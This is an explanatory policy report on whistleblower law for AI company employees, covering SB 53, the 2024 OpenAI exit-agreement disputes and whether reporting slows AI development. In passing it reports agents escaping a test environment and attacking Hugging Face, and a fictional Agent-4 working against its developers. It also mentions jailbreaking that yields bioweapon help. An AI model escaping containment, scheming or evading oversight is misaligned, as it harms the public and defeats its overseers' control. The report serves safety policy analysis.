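# Whistleblower protections for AI company employees and the pace of AI development

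## What whistleblower protection is and how a slowdown would be recognised

Whistleblower protection is a legal rule that bars an employer from silencing or punishing a worker who reports certain dangers or violations to certain recipients. Such rules have covered railway workers, food packers and bank staff in the United States for years. AI companies entered the debate in 2024, when news broke that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it. California has since included a rule for AI companies in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

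Supporters mostly defend these rules as a way to get information to the government. Whether the rules also slow AI development is a separate question. A rule about firing people does not directly affect a training run, the long computation in which a company builds a model. Any effect depends on what employees know, what they do with that knowledge and how other people respond.

### What employees know

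Much of the information about the dangers of advanced AI stays inside a few companies. This includes safety test results, security failures, and the schedules that determine how much testing a model gets. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about their systems' abilities and safeguards and have only weak duties to share it with governments. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early draft of SB 53, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), warns that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these models without help from insiders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom appointed, likewise concludes that developers have the fullest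 picture of what their models can do and what could go wrong.

The imbalance is greatest for models that a company uses only in-house. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a product on sale produces user complaints, outside research and press coverage, while an internal system produces none of these. They compare this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors sit on site, and with drug companies, which must hand over trial protocols before testing begins. AI developers owe most of their disclosures only once they release something, so the public often learns about unreleased models from people close to those models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had internal models far more powerful than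 their public ones, and had trouble controlling them in tests.

Governments could also learn about AI companies in other ways, such as testing before release or outside audits. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, observed that the United States had made few of these compulsory. They expected insiders to stay important even if it did, and pointed to securities trading, which the government regulates closely. The US securities regulator has still paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

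### The four parts of a whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws differ considerably, and the differences determine which reports they can encourage. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), sorts the rules by whom they protect, what those people may report, to whom they may report it, and what remedy they have if their employer retaliates.

Many whistleblower laws protect only employees. This leaves out people who are well placed to see trouble at AI companies, which often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses).

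Some whistleblower laws protect only employees who report lawbreaking, while others also protect those who report danger. Illinois, for example, protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains.

A reporting channel is a permitted way for a worker to raise a concern, either inside the company or with a public authority. The press is usually not a permitted recipient. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls a right to go public unprecedented in the United States and does not recommend one, though the guide otherwise asks for broad protection.

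Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other punishment of a worker for making a report. A worker who suffers it can typically sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or their old job back. Employees of AI companies have an unusual amount to lose. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data in which median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with roughly half of it in equity, which existing whistleblower statutes do not explicitly mention. Many staff also hold work visas tied to their jobs.

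A contract can undercut all four parts. A worker who has signed a broad nondisclosure agreement may stay quiet for fear of a lawsuit, even if a court would probably refuse to enforce the agreement. LawAI therefore recommends that a whistleblower law state outright that no contract can waive its protections.

### California's general law and its gap

No single federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, and state law covers some of the rest. Most leading AI companies are based in California, so before any AI statute existed, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code was the law that mattered most to their staff.

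Under the text reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), an employer may not retaliate against an employee for reporting information to the police or another public agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It also may not adopt a policy that prevents such reports. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. An employer that retaliates owes the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, on top of other remedies, and a court may add legal fees. At the Anthropic salary above, $10,000 is about a week's pay, so any deterrent effect must come mainly from the prospect of a lawsuit for damages.

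One subsection bars employers from punishing an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would break the law. An engineer could in principle use this protection to delay a project without reporting anything to anyone.

Section 1102.5 covers only violations of law, though, and many of the dangers that worry AI staff involve none. In an example from LawAI, internal tests show that a model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and a tester tells the government. Unless the release broke some law or regulation, section 1102.5 does not stop the company from firing the tester. Bullock and Arnold describe a less clear case, in which a company knows that its model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its own staff consider flimsy,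 and misstates the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but the employee has to decide whether to report before one, when nobody can say with confidence that the conduct is illegal. Even a company that skips the steps in its own safety policy may break no law, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

Trade secret law leaves the same gap. Section 1102.5 does not stop employers from acting against employees who disclose trade secrets, which could plausibly include unpublished test results. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. The tester in the bioweapon example would therefore risk being fired and sued. SB 53 closes part of the gap for some employees and some very large dangers.

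### From a report to a delay

For a report to slow a company, four things have to happen in order. Someone knows of a danger. That person reports it. The recipient acts. The action delays work. As a rough model, the chance that a given danger ends in a delay is a product:

P(delay) = P(someone knows) × P(report, if known) × P(action, if reported) × P(delay, if action)

Whistleblower protection mainly affects whether insiders report the dangers they know about. Suppose, with invented figures, that insiders know of 90% of serious dangers and report 20% of those, that recipients act on 30% of reports, and that 30% of those actions delay anything. Then 1.6% of dangers lead to a delay. A law that doubled reporting would raise this to 3.2%. If reporting stayed at 20% but recipients acted on 90% of reports and half of their actions caused delay, the figure would be 8.1%. Protection's effect on the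 pace of AI therefore depends heavily on whether recipients act on reports and whether their actions cause delay.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides some evidence on the early steps. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault, which fits the idea that knowledge starts inside. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and fear of it affected more than 40%. This supports the claim that protection could lead to more reports, but the sample includes only famous people whose reports succeeded, most of whom spoke up under their own names despite the risk. It leaves out the people who stayed silent, to whom a new law would matter most.

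Whistleblowers' reports may also come far too late for a model that is due out next month. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which is quick enough for a fraud that lasts for years (the median in the sample was about three).

How a recipient responds to a report depends on their power to stop work, meaning their legal or practical ability to halt a training run, a test or a release. A chief executive has this power, a junior manager mostly does not, and a public authority has it only if a law grants it. California's Attorney General, for instance, runs a whistleblower hotline, but its role is to refer calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation. It is unclear which authority that would be for a danger that breaks no law. Ganz and Koch consider an agency with the power to act just as important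 as the protection itself.

The steps also affect one another, which the simple product does not account for. Beri and Baker found that a common deterrent to reporting is doubt that anyone would act, and Ganz and Koch call it the primary one. A recipient with real powers would therefore probably get more reports and do more with each one.

Finally, acting on a whistleblower's report need not delay development. The company might fix the flaw in an afternoon or correct a misleading public statement, or a regulator might impose a fine. Each of these could be good for safety without changing the development schedule.

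Whistleblower protection can also slow development indirectly, without anyone making a report. Managers who expect that someone would report them may take more care from the start, run an extra test, or delay a release they could not defend. Beri and Baker apply this reasoning to international agreements on AI: a country has less reason to cheat if a whistleblower is likely to expose it. The same logic should hold for a company and its regulator, provided that exposure would harm the company. This effect is hard to study because it leaves no complaint or investigation to examine. The best hope of detecting it is to compare companies covered by a whistleblower law with similar companies that are not.

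The law itself adds very little delay. Bullock and Arnold stress that a protection statute of the kind they favour requires employers only to refrain from retaliation, with no licence, test or paperwork, and they think it highly unlikely that such a rule could significantly hinder innovation. They are surely right about the compliance burden, but their argument does not cover delays caused by the reports themselves.

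### Three measures of pace

"Slower" can mean a later product release, a paused training run or test, or slower growth in the capability of the best models.

A release is the easiest to observe because its date is public, though outsiders seldom know what date the company had planned. Pauses have become visible too. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August 2026 and shifted resources towards safety. The pause came after OpenAI's experimental agents left their test environment in July and attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also cites early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. Another pause followed in September, the second in three months according to KQED's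 *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work.

Pauses like these count as effects of whistleblower protection only if an employee's report, or the expectation of one, helped cause them and the employee would have kept quiet without the protection.

Growth in capability matters most for the argument about pace and is the hardest to measure. The usual approach is to plot the best available model's test scores over time and look for a bend in the line. But outsiders can mostly test only released models. If a company holds back a finished model for six months, the public line flattens while progress inside the company continues. One check is to wait for the model's release and see whether scores jump back to the old trend, which would show that capability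 never slowed. Also, if one company stops and an equally strong rival does not, the best model in the world still improves on roughly the old schedule.

A company can therefore delay a release without slowing its progress in capability. This is a realistic possibility at AI companies because they use their strongest models to build the next ones, and can keep doing so while a launch is postponed. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code, and they argue that internal use sets the timetable for later public systems. Mills found people at both Anthropic and OpenAI debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and reserve them for internal use. Under such a policy, capability could keep growing at full speed, but only employees would see it.

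A long enough launch delay might still slow progress in capability, because sales help pay for the next training run, though a delay of a few weeks probably would not. A pause in training affects capability more directly than a postponed launch does, but its effect depends on how long it lasts and whether the company makes up the time afterwards.

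## Theoretical arguments on whether easier reporting slows development

Senators Chris Coons and Chuck Grassley presented the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill they introduced in 2025, mainly as a source of information. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the announcement from Coons's office, Grassley calls whistleblowers one of the best ways for Congress to keep pace with the industry. The further argument for a slowdown is that once Congress, a regulator or a chief executive knows about a danger, one of them may hold up the work that causes it.

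### Reports that start investigations

In a letter quoted by Senator Grassley's office in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, groups that back the bill argue that earlier whistleblowers often exposed conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal, which gave policymakers the evidence they needed to act. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, expects the bill to bring early warnings to senior managers as well as officials, so the company might step in first.

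An example with invented figures illustrates how much delay easier reporting could cause. Suppose that insiders know of 80% of serious problems and report 20% of those, that recipients act on 30% of the reports, and that each action delays a project by eight weeks. The expected delay is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 8 = 0.38 weeks per problem, or just under three days. If a new law raised reporting to 50%, the expected delay would be 0.96 weeks.

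| Invented case | Known | Reported | Acted on | Expected delay per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 80% | 20% | 30% | 0.38 weeks |
| More reports | 80% | 50% | 30% | 0.96 weeks |
| More reports, but weaker ones | 80% | 50% | 12% | 0.38 weeks |
| No recipient can act | 80% | 50% | 0% | 0 weeks |

If the delays came one after another, a company with ten such problems a year would lose about four weeks a year before the law and ten weeks a year after it. It would lose less time if the delays overlapped.

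The third row allows for the possibility that easier reporting lowers the share of reports acted on. People with very strong evidence may come forward even without protection, so the reports a law adds may be weaker on average. An agency with a fixed staff would also have less time for each report. In the example, a fall in the share from 30% to 12% cancels the law's whole effect. This is one reason to take seriously Beri and Baker's advice that a whistleblower office needs enough staff and money to sift its tips.

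### The expectation of being reported

Protection can also change what a company does when nobody files a report. Suppose managers know of a flaw in a model and must choose between launching on schedule and taking time to fix it. Let C be the cost of the delay, p the chance that someone exposes the flaw if they launch anyway, F the penalty and R the loss of reputation, including lost customers. A company that cares only about money delays when

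C < p × (F + R)

Whistleblower protection raises p, the chance of exposure. In another example with invented figures, delaying a launch costs the company $100 million, while exposure brings a $1 million fine and a $300 million reputational loss. If p is 20%, the expected loss from launching is about $60 million, so the company launches. If p is 50%, the expected loss is about $150 million, so it waits.

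The fine barely matters in this example. SB 53 caps its civil penalties at $1 million per violation, while a company with $50 billion in annual revenue (also an invented figure) takes in about $137 million a day. A delay that cost the company even 1% of one day's revenue would cost more than the maximum fine for one violation. Deterrence at a leading AI company therefore has to come almost entirely from R.

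This creates a trade-off for lawmakers. A company's reputation suffers when customers, investors or voters learn about the flaw, but most proposals protect only employees who report confidentially to an agency, not employees who talk to a newspaper. If the agency keeps the report secret and does nothing, R is close to zero.

Beri and Baker's sample of famous cases gives some reason to doubt that exposure is a strong deterrent. In at least 67% of the cases the organisation had already had a whistleblowing case, and in at least 53% it later had another. But the median organisation had about 38,000 employees, and an organisation that large could easily have several cases over the decades even if fear of exposure prevented many others.

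### Insiders as verifiers of a pause

Whistleblowers might matter much more if governments agreed to limit AI development. A country that kept to the limit would fall behind a rival that secretly broke it, so each side would want a way to catch the other cheating.

Several proposals for slowing AI development include a role for insiders. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The plan depends on a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote the plan. In their summary of an interview with him, Rodriguez and Cox list whistleblower protections among the policies worth pursuing in the near term, alongside chip tracking and limits on companies' research computing.

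*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip). According to its notes, inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 such chips and probably one with 10,000. The prospects are unclear at 1,000, and the search may become quite difficult below 100. Insiders could help most with clusters that small, because satellites and power meters are of little use in finding them, but the people who install and run them know they exist. The draft therefore relies on whistleblower protections to help detect new clusters.

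Other proposals describe how reporting would work in practice. *Article X*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, provides for secure and optionally anonymous reporting channels. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes guarantees of asylum and channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and estimates that governments could have a whistleblower programme ready in less than a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that employees be allowed to read, in confidence, some of what their employer told inspectors, and that they meet the inspectors regularly in person.

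*Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates whistleblower programmes as simple and well precedented but of uncertain reliability, because they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. It counts 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each person who knew about a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it (an invented figure), the probability of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94%, if 287 people knew, and 18% if 20 people knew.

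Suppose protection doubled each person's chance of reporting to 2%. The chance that at least one person reports would rise from 94% to nearly 100% in the large project, and from 18% to 33% in the small one. So protection adds most when few people know about a project, which is also when a government can pick the most loyal staff and watch them closely. AI is likely to reduce the number of people who need to know, because a secret training run needs fewer human accomplices as AI systems take over more of the engineering. People would still build the data centres and lead the organisation.

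AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) recommends an alternative that would rely less on whistleblowers. The United States and China would place human inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to work logs, code and internal messages. Whistleblowers would still be useful for finding undeclared projects.

These arguments depend on an agreement to slow development, which does not yet exist. If governments are reluctant to agree mainly because they fear cheating, better reporting could help bring about a slowdown. AI Frontiers argues that low-tech inspection could already deal with cheating and that what is missing is political will, which a whistleblower law does not create.

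### The leak in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes an insider's report that leads to a slowdown. An invented American company, OpenBrain, has a system called Agent-4 that does AI research far faster than people can. In September 2027, the company's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them and report this in an internal memo. The safety team wants to shelve the system, but company leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

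In October, a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials. The committee must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4, and the story has a separate ending for each decision.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, later shuts it down, and builds a more transparent replacement that multiplies the speed of AI research by 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. By December the Chinese rival has caught up. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and OpenBrain makes quick fixes that hide the warning signs. The writers based the race ending on what seemed most plausible to them, then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans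 to stay in control.

This story is specific enough to examine, although it cannot show how often leaks lead to slowdowns. The leak comes after an internal warning fails. It matters because it brings in outsiders with the power to stop work, and even then the outcome would be reversed if two committee members changed sides. The slowdown also applies to only one company, so the world's best AI keeps improving through the rival's work.

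Whistleblower protection probably would not have changed much in this story. The leaker goes to a newspaper even though American whistleblower laws generally do not protect leaks to the press. Protection might have mattered more a few months earlier, when OpenBrain sidelines or fires staff who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. But OpenBrain does this while introducing security clearances that its defence contract requires, so a dismissed employee might struggle to prove the real motive.

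A commenter on the group's later plan, in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, worries that the people in charge can still explain away the evidence when it appears. This happens in the race ending.

### Information without the power to act

The simplest argument for no effect, given in the last row of the table, is that if nobody who receives a report can halt anything, the expected delay is zero, however strong the protection and however many people come forward. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who testified to the Senate in September 2024, raised this problem. According to UntoldMag, he recommended a list of government contacts who understand the issues and can act on them.

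Some supporters of whistleblower protection accept that it will have little immediate effect on the pace of AI development, and even count this in its favour. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should gather information and expertise about AI now, while avoiding heavy regulation, so that they can respond competently if a serious danger appears. They favour whistleblower protection as part of this plan and think it places almost no burden on developers today. It could still contribute to a large slowdown later if reports persuaded a government to use or create a power to stop work.

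### Staff who hold equity

Employees of AI companies may also prefer not to slow their employer down. A hypothetical employee with $2 million in company shares would lose $100,000 if a report lowered the share price by 5%. A ban on retaliation would not compensate for this loss, because the loss does not come from retaliation.

The staff revolt at OpenAI in November 2023 is the clearest evidence of how strong such incentives can be. On a Friday, the company's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors reversed the decision and resigned (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). Altman was reinstated within days, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed changes to the board in a statement reproduced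 by Fortune (2023).

OpenAI staff had a lot of money at stake. Fortune (2023) reported that they were selling shares to investors at an $86 billion valuation, and that the buyers had not yet paid. Its reporter also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the petition. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), citing Business Insider interviews, adds that employees had little wish to work at Microsoft and worried about losing money if they moved there. Some used the threat to leave to get Altman back.

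OpenAI's board had more direct power over the company than any regulator did, yet 97% of the staff signed a letter opposing its removal of Sam Altman. This suggests that formal power to stop work may be ineffective when the people who do the work oppose its use. It is weaker evidence about how the staff would respond to a danger, because the board had shown them no dangerous test result and many may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or under pressure from colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped to remove Altman, also signed.

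Whistleblowing also needs only one willing person, and 23 employees did not sign. The equity held by the other 747 would affect how the company responds to a report more than whether it receives one. Some people also consider more than money when deciding whether to report. Beri and Baker found apparent moral motives in at least 87% of their cases.

Incentives may also depend on what staff ask for. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) describes a very different petition, signed in July 2026, in which AI workers asked the US government to help with a plan to slow AI down. A slowdown that binds every company does less damage to one employer's share value, relative to its rivals, than a report that delays only that employer.

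### Secrecy, exit and voice

Protection could make dangers harder to discover, because a company that expects reports may write less down and let fewer people see its test results. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a law raises the reporting rate from 20% to 50%, but the company's new secrecy cuts the share of problems that insiders know about from 80% to 32%. The expected delay then stays at 0.38 weeks.

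An old argument about trade secrets makes it plausible that easier reporting would lead AI companies to restrict access to information. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts a suggestion by the legal scholar Mark Lemley that firms with legal protection for their software secrets need to invest less in physical barriers such as encryption, and may share more information as a result. By the same logic, a company that loses some legal control over what its staff disclose has a reason to let fewer of them see it. California law forbids policies that stop employees from reporting violations, but a company can usually give security as its reason for restricting access.

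However, a company that restricted internal access to information to avoid whistleblowers might become somewhat slower as well as less safe. AI Frontiers describes researchers who move between teams and post breakthroughs on the company's internal chat. If they could no longer see each other's results, they would repeat experiments and miss ideas.

Whistleblower protection may also retain people who would otherwise resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation in decline: members can leave, which is exit, or stay and complain, which is voice. Protection makes voice less risky, so a cautious engineer who would have quit may instead report a concern and keep building models in the meantime. If the company ignores the report, the law's only effect is to keep a skilled worker there.

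This effect on pace is probably small, because a leading AI company can replace most individual employees and increasingly hands their work to AI. Employees who stay also keep learning things that former employees cannot know, which raises the chance that someone spots the next problem.

Hirschman also held that voice works better when backed by a credible threat of exit. OpenAI's staff showed this in 2023, when they changed the company's leadership within days by threatening to leave together. A single protected whistleblower has far less leverage. If cautious employees at several companies threatened to leave over a dangerous launch, they might delay it more effectively than any report to an agency could, but whistleblower laws usually protect reports, not threats to resign.

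### Whether protection burdens innovation

The groups that wrote in support of the federal bill say that accountability "must accompany innovation", and the bill's sponsors also present safety and progress as compatible. LawAI says whistleblower laws place minimal burden on industry, and notes that an early version of SB 53 won approval from some prominent opponents of SB 1047, a broader California AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

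The main objection on industry's behalf concerns trade secrets. LawAI concedes that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a competitor's methods by hiring an employee who knew them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research, because rivals would soon share any breakthrough. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments copy it. LawAI proposes a formal government channel for reports, and possibly protecting only reports made through it. This largely meets the objection but gives up publicity, which provides most of the deterrent effect.

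Winter and Bullock also consider the cost of defending against frivolous lawsuits by disgruntled former employees. They expect this cost to rise only marginally and say the increase would not seriously hinder innovation. That is almost certainly true for companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

The remaining delay comes from successful reports. Defenders of protection could argue that this delay is worthwhile, or that it prevents a longer one. Winter and Bullock come close to the second argument when they write that a better-informed government will respond less heavy-handedly in an emergency. Suppose that a serious accident would shut a project down for 26 weeks (another invented figure) and that acting on a report delays the project by eight weeks. Acting on the report then saves time overall only if it lowers the chance of the accident by at least 31 percentage points, and few individual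 problems are likely to be that dangerous. If the company can fix the problem in one week, the threshold falls to about 4 percentage points, so early reports about problems that are quick to fix could plausibly speed development up.

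## The 2024 disputes over OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024, OpenAI released most of its former employees from a promise never to criticise it, which suddenly left them freer to speak about the company. The launch dates of OpenAI's products are public, so researchers can check them for signs that the company slowed down afterwards.

### How the exit agreements worked

On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a nondisparagement agreement, a contract in which they promised never to criticise the company. Former employees could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

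Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned, usually by staying for an agreed time. Tech workers tend to regard it as theirs, like salary they have already received, and at OpenAI it often made up most of a person's pay. Departing staff therefore agreed to silence to keep equity they had already earned, and the company offered them nothing new in return.

OpenAI also put departing employees under time pressure. Its separation letter gave them 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or forfeit their equity, and in at least two cases the papers expired after seven days. Company representatives resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. When one former employee hired a lawyer anyway, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can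 turn their shares into cash. An employee excluded from these sales could own shares worth millions on paper and have no practical way to sell them.

OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but the threat was enough to get most departing employees to sign. Because the agreement itself was secret, outsiders also couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing about OpenAI was content with the company or afraid of losing their equity.

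### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose job included forecasting AI progress. According to a New York Times story republished by the NZ Herald, he told Sam Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety" and put more effort into guarding against AI's risks. Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

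Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he was not yet sure what he would say. He was prepared to lose all of his vested equity, which was worth roughly $1.7 million. In an online discussion started by the user simeon_c, he estimated that this was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

Kokotajlo was still bound by a confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI. Refusing the exit papers let him keep the right to call the company reckless, but it didn't free him to publish its internal test results. Those results would be far more useful than his criticism to a regulator deciding whether to delay a model's release.

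### OpenAI's retreat

Altman apologised on X on 18 May, the day after Vox's first report. He said he had not known about the equity provision, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. Vox then published company documents that made his denial harder to believe. In April 2023, Altman had signed incorporation papers for the company that holds OpenAI's equity, and they contained several clauses that let OpenAI take back vested equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it only about a month before.

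Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that Altman and other executives answered employees' questions at a meeting on 22 May. The next day, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

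In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov disputed Altman's denial in a court declaration, saying Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how involved he was, according to Fortune (2025). Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic, a competitor, made the declaration in support of a brief by former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

OpenAI released former staff from the non-disparagement clause six days after the first report. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) credit media coverage for the release and say that the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. The timing supports their view of the coverage, although Altman said that the company had already started to fix the paperwork. Either way, OpenAI gave up little, because no product or training run depended on the clause.

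### The open letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME reported that eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two were from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee to sign by name was at Google DeepMind. Three computer scientists endorsed the letter: Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook.

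The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreement may forbid criticism of the company over risk, and the company may not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. Current and former employees get a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
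3. The company supports open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. The company does not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

In the fourth request, which went furthest, the signatories asked that employees be free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process existed. They accepted that people should try that process first once it existed, and that they should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily.

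They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. California's section 1102.5 has the same gap. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who represented the group without charge, called employees "an important line of safety defence" and said it would fail if they could not speak without retribution.

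None of the letter's four requests was for a pause, a slower schedule or a limit on training, so a company could have accepted them all without changing any release dates. Members of the group wanted more, and Kokotajlo told the New York Times that a democratically accountable body should oversee the development of human-level AI.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It said it already had ways for staff to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. A week earlier it had announced a new Safety and Security Committee, which included many of its own board members, according to VentureBeat. Google DeepMind appears not to have replied publicly.

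Some readers thought the accusations lacked detail. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the New York Times story. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India without the approval of a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI, and that some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft disputed this at the time. Platformer suggested that the signatories' contracts may have forbidden them to say more. That is plausible, since the release of 23 May covered criticism but left confidentiality agreements in place. Those agreements also make the letter poor evidence of how much danger insiders knew about.

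### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Another OpenAI dispute became public at about the same time. In April 2024, the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In an interview that June with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important research secrets. He said he shared the memo with some board members after a serious security incident, and that the company gave him a formal warning.

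OpenAI's stated reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. He had sent a brainstorming document about safety and security preparations to three outside researchers for comment. He said that he had first removed anything sensitive, that colleagues often shared documents this way, and that OpenAI told him it had fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the concerns he raised internally, including with the board, led to his departure, and said the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

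Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he raised security concerns and that he shared a document, so the dispute is about motive, which is hard to prove in most retaliation cases. Section 1102.5 probably would not have helped him much unless he reasonably believed that the weak security broke a law.

His case also shows that an insider who raises an alarm may not want to slow AI down. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must keep its lead over China in AI and guard its laboratories much more closely. Acting on his memo might have slowed OpenAI's researchers somewhat by adding security procedures, but it would also have made it harder for rivals to catch up by theft.

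### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers also complained about the exit agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. An SEC rule bars companies from impeding anyone who wants to tell the agency about a possible breach of securities law. The rule is useful to AI staff because it applies to the contract itself. A whistleblower has to show only that the company's paperwork discourages people from contacting the SEC, not that any AI model is dangerous or illegal.

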